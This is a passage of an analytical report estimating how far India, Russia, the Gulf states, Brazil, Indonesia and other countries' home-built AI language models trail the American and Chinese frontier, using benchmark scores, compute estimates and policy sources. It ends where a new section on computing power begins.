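DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and at the end of 2025 it had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, began at Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, but by July 2026 investors valued it at about $65 billion. The other two, Alibaba and ByteDance, are large technology companies. Alibaba makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a leading video generator, Seedance,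 and a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users.

Newcomers can also move up quickly. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Several laboratories near the frontier can keep a country's lag short because they release models at different times. If each new model is five months behind at release and each laboratory releases one every six months, a country with one laboratory would see its lag grow to eleven months before the next release. With three laboratories taking turns, a new model would appear every two months and the lag would never exceed seven months. Something like this happened in 2026, when DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released strong models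 in April, June and July.

Gul's main argument is that China doesn't depend on any one company, so one or two could fail badly without the country losing its place. This holds for a failed training run or a bad management decision, but less well for problems that affect every company at once. American safeguards against distillation have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and the new limits on overseas computing could delay both further.

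Chinese AI companies also share a financial weakness. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Its analyst expects that the industry would need a shakeout to become sustainable. Having fewer laboratories would lengthen the gaps between strong Chinese models, though each survivor might have more chips to train its next one.

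## How far behind are India and Russia?

Laboratories in India and Russia have trained large models from scratch, but their best models are probably about two years behind the American frontier. Estimates of this gap are much rougher than those for China because few independent groups test Indian or Russian models. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a June ranking of 85 models by their Artificial Analysis scores, includes none from either country.

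India can buy American chips legally but has spent little on training models. Russia has skilled engineers, and its largest bank pays for its main model, but sanctions have cut off its legal supply of advanced chips.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,371 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time) to spend over five years. About 1,971 crore, or $240 million, is for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. Under the scheme, which Sachdeva describes in *From Proposals to Products*, the IT ministry invites proposals, and expert committees judge them on criteria such as technical approach, the team's record and fit with India's languages and industries. The winners get cheap computing time and some money for data and staff, and they keep the intellectual property in their models.

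The ministry received 506 proposals and has approved 20, for 12 large models and eight small ones. The best-known developers are Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering school IIT Bombay. Other projects are more specialised. Gnani.ai makes voice models, and Tech Mahindra is building a Hindi model for secondary schools, starting with physics.

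The government gives most of this help as a discount on chips. The Free Press Journal's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* reports, citing Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar, that about 20 start-ups got access at 40% off and that the government paid the subsidy to cloud companies, not directly to Sarvam. Sarvam trained its models on 4,096 H100s, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*. OpenAI was using about 400 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

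Demand for the subsidised chips is well above supply. Sachdeva reports that 43 of the proposals were for large language models needing at least 2,000 chips each, or at least 86,000 in total. By November 2025 the government had arranged for 38,000 for all users. Das (2025), in *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February*, reports that Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official, conceded that month that India was behind the United States and China and had been short of computing power, data and capital. Singh said India would need more investment from industry to approach the world's best.

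### Sarvam 105B and India's lag

Sarvam released its earlier model, Sarvam M, in May 2025. The company had fine-tuned Mistral Small, a French model, instead of training its own, and Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift* reports that critics doubted such a model could count as sovereign. In February 2026 Sarvam responded with two models it had trained from scratch in India, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B.

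Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for each piece of text. This design, called mixture-of-experts, makes a model cheaper to train and run. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points on the company's index, the smaller one 12 and Sarvam M 8. Foreign open-weight models about the size of Sarvam 105B scored higher, with Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air at 23, Mistral Small 4 at 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 33.

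To turn 18 points into a lag in months, we need the scores of older frontier models on the same version of the index, because scores can change a lot between versions. Version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1 on 16 June 2026. MEO Advisors copied the index's scores on 7 June, before that change, and they match those in the April article wherever both list the same model. The table adds a more exact score for Sarvam 105B from LLMBase's *Model Comparison*.

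| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o, updated version | August 2024 | 18.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 34.6 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | **March 2026** | **18.2** |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 60.2 |

Sarvam 105B is closest to the GPT-4o of August 2024. Sarvam published the weights on 6 March 2026, so it was about 19 months behind at release. This is a minimum, because MEO Advisors' list leaves out the Claude and Gemini models of 2024. If Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, also scored above 18.2, the lag was more than 20 months.

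The lag also varies a lot between skills. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, LLMBase lists 26% for Sarvam 105B and 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is 28 months older. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Sarvam 105B scores 10% and GPT-4 Turbo 3%. One likely reason is that Sarvam 105B can reason in writing before it answers, which GPT-4 Turbo does not do.

Sarvam's own results look much better than its index score. The company reports 90.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also says the model beats DeepSeek R1 on some tests. There is little sign that Sarvam inflated these numbers. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it reports 78.7%, according to AIgazine's *Sarvam AI releases 105B model*, while LLMBase lists 73.8%. This gap of about five points is the same as the average gap SPAR found between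 developers' scores and independent ones.

The choice of tests explains more of the contrast. MMLU and MATH-500 are old tests on which most strong models now do well. Artificial Analysis also uses Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests models on tasks in a computer terminal. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of these tasks, and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. Sarvam 105B also tends to guess rather than decline to answer, which greatly lowered its score on a test that penalises wrong answers.

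On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711. In the company's internal tests, it averages 73.9 on eight benchmarks for conversational agents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averages 74.0 on the same benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averages 66.3, according to The Free Press Journal. Both rivals are light, cheap models, well below the frontier.

India's lag in December 2026 depends on how much this update improved the model. If it brought no improvement, India's best model would still be at the frontier's August 2024 level, 28 months behind. An optimistic assumption is that the new version is as good overall as Google's previous light model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That model scored 33.5 on the old index, a level the frontier reached in about March 2025, so the lag would be about 20 months. The actual lag is probably between these two estimates.

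BharatGen's Param2 does not change this estimate. It has 17 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as Sarvam's model, so it is very unlikely to be India's strongest, although size is a poor guide to quality. Param2 is this small even though BharatGen received the programme's largest award, up to 989 crore rupees (about $120 million at the 2024 exchange rate). The consortium describes the model, which supports 22 Indian languages, as a step towards one with a trillion parameters.

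### GigaChat

GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sber, has the best claim to independence of any Russian model. It was well behind from the start. In November 2024 Sber presented GigaChat MAX, which scored 80% on MMLU, a result American models had reached more than a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian AI struggles in its own language* (2025).

Sber has since built much larger models. According to the developer's description on SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* page, that model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and Sber trained it from scratch on 14 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sber's team submitted an updated version, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, to the Russian-language leaderboard MERA, where it scored 0.712 in March 2026 and ranked 22nd, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026).

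In June 2025, Clark reported in *Import AI 417* that an older model, GigaChat 2 Max, ranked much higher on the same leaderboard, in sixth place, with a lower score of 0.67. Changes to the leaderboard may explain some of the fall in rank, but the simplest explanation is that Sber's models improved while many others improved faster. Russian-language tests should also favour a Russian developer, so GigaChat would probably rank lower on a general leaderboard.

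Sber's newest flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, is smaller, with 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. The GigaChat team compares it with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025. Across 15 tests, GigaChat averages 60.1 and V3.2 averages 61.0. The two are nearly equal at fixing bugs in real software (43% and 45%), and GigaChat is better on MERA's text tasks. But GigaChat completes only 13% of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, against 29% for V3.2.

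Sber reported these results itself, and Clark has been suspicious of the company's numbers before. In 2025 he thought the jump in coding scores from GigaChat's open models to its closed ones, from 0.378 to 0.871, was improbably large. But Sber has published the weights of GigaChat 3.5, so outsiders can check these results more easily.

If GigaChat 3.5 really is level with V3.2, Sber would be about 20 months behind the United States and 17 behind China in December 2026. V3.2 scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as the best American models of spring 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025. The lag may be longer, because GigaChat 3.5 answers without reasoning first and Sber compared it with a version of V3.2 that does the same, while Epoch AI's score for V3.2 probably reflects its stronger reasoning mode.

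Sber's executives give much shorter lags. In June 2026 the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said that Russia was six to eight months behind China and that China was about half a year behind the United States (RIA Novosti, *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России*, 2026). In October Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, estimated a lag of six months behind China and perhaps 12 behind the best American models (Фещук, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026).

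Some of the difference may be because the executives measure the lag at a model's release, when it is shortest. They also have an interest in reporting a short lag. Their estimates are most useful as a lower limit, since a state bank has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

### Russian models built on Qwen

Most other leading Russian models start from Chinese weights. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that *Novaya Gazeta Europe*, an exiled Russian newspaper, tested the main Russian models and concluded that only GigaChat is not based on Alibaba's Qwen. T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0 uses Qwen3-32B, and Cotype, from the phone operator MTS, uses Qwen-2.5-32B. The online retailer Wildberries also built its BerryLM on Qwen.

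Yandex, Russia's main search company, acknowledges doing the same. According to its documentation, it started one training pipeline from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, and Alice AI, its current flagship, from those of Qwen3-235B. Yandex says starting from Qwen3 took about a tenth of the training time. T-Bank says it saved up to 90% of the cost, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

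Outside testers seldom include Alice AI or its predecessor, YandexGPT, in comparisons, but Alice AI's origins give some idea of its level. Further training on Russian text can make a model much better at Russian without making it much better at mathematics or programming. If that happened here, Alice AI is probably close to the 2025 version of Qwen3 in general ability, which would put it about as far behind the frontier as GigaChat.

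Sources disagree about how independent GigaChat is. The Russia Program cites reports that Sber, too, gave a Chinese model additional training. *Novaya Gazeta* found only that DeepSeek V3 had "inspired" GigaChat, which Sber's developers acknowledge. Borrowing a published design is common and does not require the other company's weights. *Novaya Gazeta* also found that GigaChat was worse than its rivals and could not solve some fairly basic problems. Sber may therefore have paid far more than T-Bank for a weaker model, though it has controlled the model's weights from the beginning.

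A law the Russian parliament passed in July 2026 makes the same distinction. A "sovereign" model is one a Russian company has developed entirely by itself, controlling every stage, while a "national" model may use foreign components if they are open source. GigaChat may be the only major Russian model that counts as sovereign.

Russian businesses often use Chinese models directly instead of Russian-branded ones. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's models handled 54% of the tokens on the company's own cloud platform, Qwen 21% and DeepSeek 14%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Since Yandex's models partly derive from Qwen, models based on Chinese weights may have handled as much as 89% of the tokens.

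### Why Russia fell behind

Gref blames Russia's lag behind China on a shortage of computing power and says that Russia is otherwise not inferior. In Realnoe Vremya's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*, he says that the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel and that he fears the lag will persist. He also says that Chinese companies have practically no limits on computing power. Chinese laboratories have in fact delayed models for lack of chips, but his description gives some idea of how few chips Sber has.

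Russia is short of AI chips, and no Russian plant makes chips that could replace Nvidia's. The Russia Program argues that Russian companies can fine-tune models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch. GigaChat is strong evidence against that, unless the reports about its Chinese origins are right. The sanctions seem to have limited the number and size of training runs without preventing them.

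Lack of money makes the shortage worse. According to bne IntelliNews, Russian developers together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American companies planned to invest at least $635 billion in 2026. ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода* reports that Valery Stromov, who runs Alice at Yandex, said Western models get 20 to 30 times as much investment. High interest rates also make borrowing for data centres expensive. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres to the grid.

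Emigration has probably hurt Russian AI too, though nobody has measured how much. In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, Mironenko cites a source who said that several people in important positions on Yandex's language-model team had gone abroad, some of them to OpenAI. Gref calls Russia's AI team "brilliant" and no worse than America's, and the engineering in GigaChat 3.5 gives his claim some support. Sber's team combined two methods of processing long texts and trained a model that beat its predecessor on most tests with about 40% fewer parameters. But a country can keep enough good engineers for one such project and still have too few for several competing laboratories.

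Censorship is the weakest explanation for the lag, though it clearly makes the products worse. A Ghent University study found that YandexGPT and GigaChat were the most politically censored of 14 models, including Chinese ones, according to Ynet's *Russia and Belarus unveil censored 'patriotic AI' to rival the West*. But Mironenko reports that Sber uses a separate censorship model, so the restrictions need not be in GigaChat's weights.

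An informal test in *iva's Shortform* also suggests that censorship does not explain Russia's lag. Sber's open-weight GigaChat 3 refused two of 21 politically sensitive questions in English and three in Russian, and showed a pro-Russian bias in three of its Russian answers. Alibaba's Qwen showed a pro-government bias on 19 of 21 questions about China. If censorship held back general ability, Alibaba should be struggling more than Sber.

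Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that the deeper cause is weak property rights and courts, which discourage private innovation. He adds that countries where a small circle holds all the power end up with technological stagnation. This helps explain why Russian founders have built successful technology companies abroad, such as the data-centre company Nebius in the Netherlands. But the argument is hard to apply as a general rule, because a small circle also holds power in China, where dozens of companies build competitive models.

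Politicians in Moscow are less candid than the executives. Sergey Boyarsky, who presented the new AI law to parliament, named China, the United States and Russia as the three countries in the AI race. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia is one of three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive uses such as government and defence, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*. Sarvam's models, developed in India, are by themselves a good reason to doubt that only three countries can do this.

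### India and Russia compared

It isn't clear which of the two countries is ahead. Russia's GigaChat 3.5 has four times as many parameters as India's Sarvam 105B, and its developer, Sber, has been training models for longer than Sarvam has. But Sarvam's model does better on three tests for which both developers report results.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
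| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82% | 76% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programs) | 72% | 56% | 59% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 86% | 91% |

The first column comes from Sarvam and the other two from Sber, so differences in testing may have affected the results. Sarvam 105B can also reason before it answers, which helps most on this kind of problem, while Sber tested the other two models without reasoning. The table is therefore poor evidence that Sarvam's model is better overall, but it makes it hard to argue that Russia has a large lead.

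Developers in both countries have trained their models with very little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Sarvam planned to use more than 17 trillion tokens, which by this rule means about 10^24 FLOP for Sarvam 105B. The same rule gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra. Grok 4's training run used roughly 500 times as much compute as Sarvam's and 170 times as much as Sber's.

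Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the leaders were probably working at these scales in late 2021 and 2022. Yet Sarvam 105B performs like a model from 2024. India's lag in ability is only about half its lag in compute because followers can use the better methods that others have developed in the meantime. Frolov similarly says that being behind lets Sber develop its models far more cheaply.

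The comparison also suggests that limited access to chips does not fully explain why Russia is behind. India has had legal access to Nvidia's chips throughout and is about as far behind. It mainly lacks money. Sarvam had raised $54 million by early 2026 and had about 15 people in the core group building its language models. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam rivals ChatGPT, Claude with AI models customised for India* valued the company at about $200 million, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The Indian AI consultant Jaspreet Bindra told Business Today that "sometimes we take too much pride in frugality", though he praises what such small teams have done.

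Money and chips together may not be enough either. Clark pointed out in June 2025 that the French company Mistral had raised more than $1 billion and could buy any Nvidia chip, yet its first reasoning model was worse than the one DeepSeek had released five months earlier under American export controls. If India's budget grew tenfold, its lag would probably shrink but might still be longer than China's.

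Sarvam is preparing for much larger models and working with partners to bring more powerful training chips to India. Kumar estimates that the infrastructure for training from scratch costs most laboratories hundreds of millions of dollars, and that reaching the frontier costs billions. Sarvam will therefore have to raise many times what it had at the start of 2026. Sber's problem is harder to solve with money. Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat during Putin's visit to China in May 2026, but Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first, and bne IntelliNews reports that Russian companies may wait years for delivery.

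## How far behind are the Gulf states, Brazil, Indonesia and others?

The UAE probably has a better home-built model than India or Russia. K2 Horizon, which a university institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2026, is about a year behind the American frontier. Saudi Arabia has trained smaller models itself, but a Chinese company built its most capable one. For Brazil, Indonesia and the other countries that mostly adapt foreign models, a lag in months means much less.

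Counterpoint Research surveyed 170 models in more than 80 countries and found that 56% of sovereign models are adapted from an existing open model, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*.

| Model | Country | Release | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-65B | Brazil | 2023 | Meta's LLaMA |
| First ALLaM models | Saudi Arabia | 2024 | Meta's Llama 2 |
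| Falcon H1 | UAE | 2025 | From scratch |
| Sahabat-AI 70B | Indonesia | 2025 | Meta's Llama |
| ALLaM 34B | Saudi Arabia | 2025 | From scratch |
| K2 Think | UAE | 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| N-ATLaS | Nigeria | 2025 | Meta's Llama 3 |
| K2 Horizon | UAE | 2026 | From scratch |
| humain-m3 | Saudi Arabia | 2026 | MiniMax's M3 |
| Jais 3 | UAE | 2026 | K2 Horizon |

### The United Arab Emirates

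Two state-backed institutions in Abu Dhabi train most of the UAE's models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), makes the K2 models. It also develops Jais, a series of Arabic models, with the American chip company Cerebras and an Emirati partner.

Falcon H1 came first in Counterpoint's ranking, ahead of every Russian and Indian model. But the ranking measures how national a model is rather than how capable it is, based on state ownership, local language, public use and whether the country trained the model itself. In January 2026 TII released Arabic versions of up to 34 billion parameters and claimed that the largest beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both then more than a year old, on an Arabic leaderboard.

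The K2 series shows that a country can move fairly quickly from adapting foreign models to building its own. IFM's first K2 Think, in September 2025, was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Three months later, IFM presented a 70-billion-parameter base model trained from scratch, and *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model approached the performance of Qwen3-235B. MBZUAI (2026) then rebuilt K2 Think on that base. The next generation, K2 Horizon, has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active.

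Outside tests confirm the progress. In late October 2026, K2 Horizon had a score of 31 on Artificial Analysis' index, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models (Artificial Analysis, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*). K2 Think V2, released nine months earlier, had an estimated score of 11 (Artificial Analysis, *K2 Think V2*). We can't tell from these scores when frontier models reached the same levels without scores for older frontier models on the same version of the index.

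A comparison with MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, gives a rough date for when the frontier passed K2 Horizon's level. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares the two models on ten measures from the index's categories, and each wins five. K2 Horizon is mostly better at tasks that involve tools, and M3 is mostly better at exam questions. In June, MEO Advisors listed M3 at 54.7 points, between GPT-5.3-Codex (53.6) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (57.2). OpenAI and Google released both of those models in February 2026, so the frontier first passed M3's level that month.

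If K2 Horizon is level with M3, it was about six and a half months behind at release and is nine or ten months behind in December. The true lag is probably longer, because Kimi K3 was about three months closer to the frontier on this index than on Epoch AI's. A similar correction would put the UAE 12 or 13 months behind. IFM also ran some of the tests itself and compared K2 Horizon with mid-range closed models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, not with the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

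Even Luna beats K2 Horizon on eight of the ten measures. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, matched Luna's overall index score in August (Willison, 2026). So a free Chinese model a fourteenth the size of K2 Horizon was probably stronger overall two weeks before the UAE released K2 Horizon as its flagship.

The description "from scratch" also needs qualifying. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2 Horizon's training mixture are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. The smaller K2 Horizon models trained on about 22 trillion tokens. If foreign models wrote much of the synthetic text, the UAE relied on those models even though it didn't use their weights. The staff are also international, working from offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

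Emirati training runs have stayed about the same size for three years, while frontier runs have kept growing. TII used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B in 2023. The rule of thumb used above for Sarvam and Sber gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the flagship. The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family took twice as much, because all its parameters are active. Better methods and data must therefore explain most of the UAE's improvement.

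Jais 3, an Emirati model from November 2026, is K2 Horizon with further training on Arabic, which raised its average score on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, depending on model size. On ArabicMMLU, a set of school and professional exam questions, the Jais team measured 71% for the Saudi ALLaM-7B, 74% for Falcon-H1-34B, 81% for Jais 2, 89% for Jais 3 and 94% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jais 3 therefore made nearly twice as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, even in Arabic.

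### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) started the ALLaM project. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that the 2024 models, of up to 70 billion parameters, used Llama 2. SDAIA also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, took over the project in May 2025 and trained ALLaM 34B from scratch that year. Nobody appears to have published an index score that would allow comparing ALLaM 34B with old frontier models.

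In September 2026 HUMAIN presented a much larger model, humain-m3, which it had commissioned from MiniMax. MiniMax gave its own M3 further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, according to HUMAIN (2026). HUMAIN says humain-m3 had the highest average on seven Arabic tests among the frontier models it tried. It may lead in Arabic, but its general ability comes from M3. It also carries M3's licence, under which MiniMax requires written permission from users with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to LabIndex's *MiniMax M3*.

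Saudi Arabia needed little compute to adapt M3. The same rule of thumb gives about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the Arabic training, a seventh of what Sarvam 105B took. The resulting model is probably about 18 months ahead of Sarvam's March release in general ability.

Besides relying on MiniMax, HUMAIN plans to develop Arabic models with the Canadian company Cohere, Semafor reports. Mistral (2026) has also announced a collaboration to support sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia.

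HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has promised that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, will run on Saudi infrastructure from 15 December. In Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, he calls the company "completely independent, resilient and sovereign". He did not name the model, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, fits the description. If it is K3, HUMAIN will control where the model runs and who can use it, but Moonshot will decide whether to release the weights of a successor.

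### Brazil and Indonesia

Brazil has a larger AI budget than India but has not used it mainly to train models. The government's July 2024 AI plan provides about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) by 2028, about three times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Nearly 14 billion reais is for business innovation projects, and less than 6 billion is for AI infrastructure and development.

The best-known Portuguese-language models are the Sabiá series from Maritaca AI, a start-up in Campinas, Brazil. In 2023 its researchers gave Meta's LLaMA further training on Portuguese text, at no more than 3% of the cost of the original training. Less than half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, they reported that the largest version matched GPT-3.5 on 14 Portuguese tests. A small team could do this because Meta had recently paid for the original training.

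Any figure for Brazil's lag would be a guess, because there is no recent Sabiá score on a scale that also covers old frontier models. Portuguese exam scores show whether a model is useful to Brazilians, but they are not enough to estimate the lag, because a model can do well on them and still be poor at long programming tasks.

Indonesia's main project, Sahabat-AI, comes from the phone operator Indosat and the app maker GoTo. They released the first models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, in November 2024. The companies started with versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 that the public programme AI Singapore had adapted to Southeast Asian languages, and trained them further on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. A 70-billion-parameter version, also based on Llama, followed in June 2025.

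Sahabat-AI has no comparable index score either, and no clear public budget. A draft government roadmap proposed a sovereign AI fund for 2027 to 2029. No Indonesian laboratory has yet trained a large model itself, so the country's capacity to do so is unproven.

### South Africa, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria and Vietnam

Nigeria and Iran have done even less training of their own. In September 2025, Nigeria's government presented N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with further training on Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian English. Iran relies mainly on adapted open-source models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

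Vietnamese and South African companies have trained very small models from scratch. PhoGPT, which Vietnam's VinAI released in 2023, has about 4 billion parameters. InkubaLM, from South Africa's Lelapa AI, has 0.4 billion. Training a model of that size takes skill, but it is weak evidence that a team could train one a hundred times larger.

The African plans depend heavily on foreign companies. According to ICTworks, a blog on technology in development work, Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among those who helped develop it. Egypt's draft policy aims for more than 250 local AI companies and less imported AI, yet foreign firms help design its university courses. South Africa had to withdraw its draft policy because the AI tools used to write it had invented citations.

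None of the five seems to have a clear public budget for training large models, or a model whose score could be used to estimate the lag in months.

### Usable capability and capacity to build

A country's lag in months normally indicates both how good a model its ministries and companies can use and how good its laboratories are at training models. When a country adapts foreign weights, the lag still indicates how good a model it can use, but it mostly reflects the training skill of a foreign developer such as Alibaba, MiniMax or Moonshot AI.

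Usable capability is the level of the best model a country can run, given its hardware and the model's licence. It can be high almost anywhere. Qwen 3.8 27B needs about 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single H100. In August it scored one point less on the Artificial Analysis index than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A ministry in Abuja or Hanoi with one good server could therefore run a model about eight months behind the frontier. The model might be much further behind in Hausa, because the index is mostly in English.

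A country's capacity to build is the level of the best model its own laboratories could train without foreign weights. It depends on engineers, money, chips and data, and it changes slowly.

Saudi Arabia shows how far apart the two numbers can be. If the Arabic training left M3's general ability intact, humain-m3 is at the frontier's February 2026 level, which makes Saudi Arabia's usable lag nine or ten months in early December. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the same index when it was released in July, so it is now about six months behind. If K3 is the model HUMAIN plans to host on 15 December, Saudi Arabia's usable lag will shrink by more than three months that day, with no change in Saudi engineers' ability to train models.

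The kingdom's capacity to build is harder to estimate, since ALLaM 34B has no index score. SDAIA's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* describes a model trained from scratch in two steps on a total of 5.2 trillion tokens. If HUMAIN used as many for ALLaM 34B, the run took about 10^24 FLOP, the same as Sarvam 105B. Sarvam's model performs like one from August 2024, and Sarvam had several more months of published research to draw on. If ALLaM 34B is no better, Saudi Arabia's capacity to build is at least 28 months behind. This second number depends on a guess about the training data and could easily be off by half a year, but it would still be about three times the usable lag.

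The two numbers are much closer for the UAE, at about a year for K2 Horizon and six months for K3. There is no second number for Indonesia.

### Should these countries build at all?

Supporters of building AI domestically argue that it gives a country more control and protects it against losing access to foreign models. In the K2 Horizon announcement (MBZUAI, 2026), MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, describes the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". Counterpoint argues that relying on foreign models has become riskier, and cites the restriction on access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A government may also want control over a model's answers, given Qwen's bias on questions about China.

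Opponents think the money would do more good elsewhere. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt leaves most governments little room for AI industrial policy, and that they often measure its full cost poorly. Grigorian would prefer that they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use AI. ICTworks adds that the loudest advocate of sovereign AI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, sells the chips every such project needs. Huang told the UAE's AI minister that putting a country's language and culture into its own model is "not that costly".

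Huang's claim is roughly right for adapting a model but not for building a frontier one. ICTworks cites a reported cost of $500 million for one GPT-5 training run, so Brazil's entire plan would pay for about eight such runs. That comparison matters less than ICTworks suggests, because hardly any of these governments are trying to match OpenAI. Maritaca and HUMAIN got useful models for a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch.

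The case for insurance depends on what the country fears losing. If an American company cuts off access to a model that runs on its servers, users lose it at once, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. Open weights therefore already protect a country against the kind of cut-off that Counterpoint cites, as long as the country has the chips to run them.

Training from scratch also protects against the end of open releases, which is a real risk because the supply is so concentrated. In April 2026 the ten best open-weight models all came from Chinese laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* presents humain-m3 as proof that China's open models let latecomers build sovereign ones at a manageable cost. This remains true only as long as Beijing and the companies allow open releases.

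But the extra protection would take a long time to help. Suppose Chinese companies stopped publishing weights this month, and Saudi Arabia had already downloaded Kimi K3, which is at about the frontier's June 2026 level. A Saudi laboratory that stayed 28 months behind the frontier would not match K3 until October 2028. For almost two years, Saudi Arabia would do better to keep using K3 and train it further. If chip deliveries also stopped, a laboratory that trained models from scratch would suffer more than one that only adapted existing models.

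Belli (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*. Belli defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and considers full self-sufficiency impossible for most countries. On this view, a government needs enough skill and choice to manage its dependence, for example by being able to switch suppliers.

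For Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria, that is a good argument for paying a modest team to test, adapt and run open models, but a weak one for funding a large training run. Such a team could tell a ministry which model to trust in its own language, and could keep improving the last available version if open releases ended. The UAE has a better case for building its own models because it can afford the training runs, and within a year its engineers went from adapting Qwen to training a model that others can build on.

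## How much computing power do these countries have, and do chip controls limit it?

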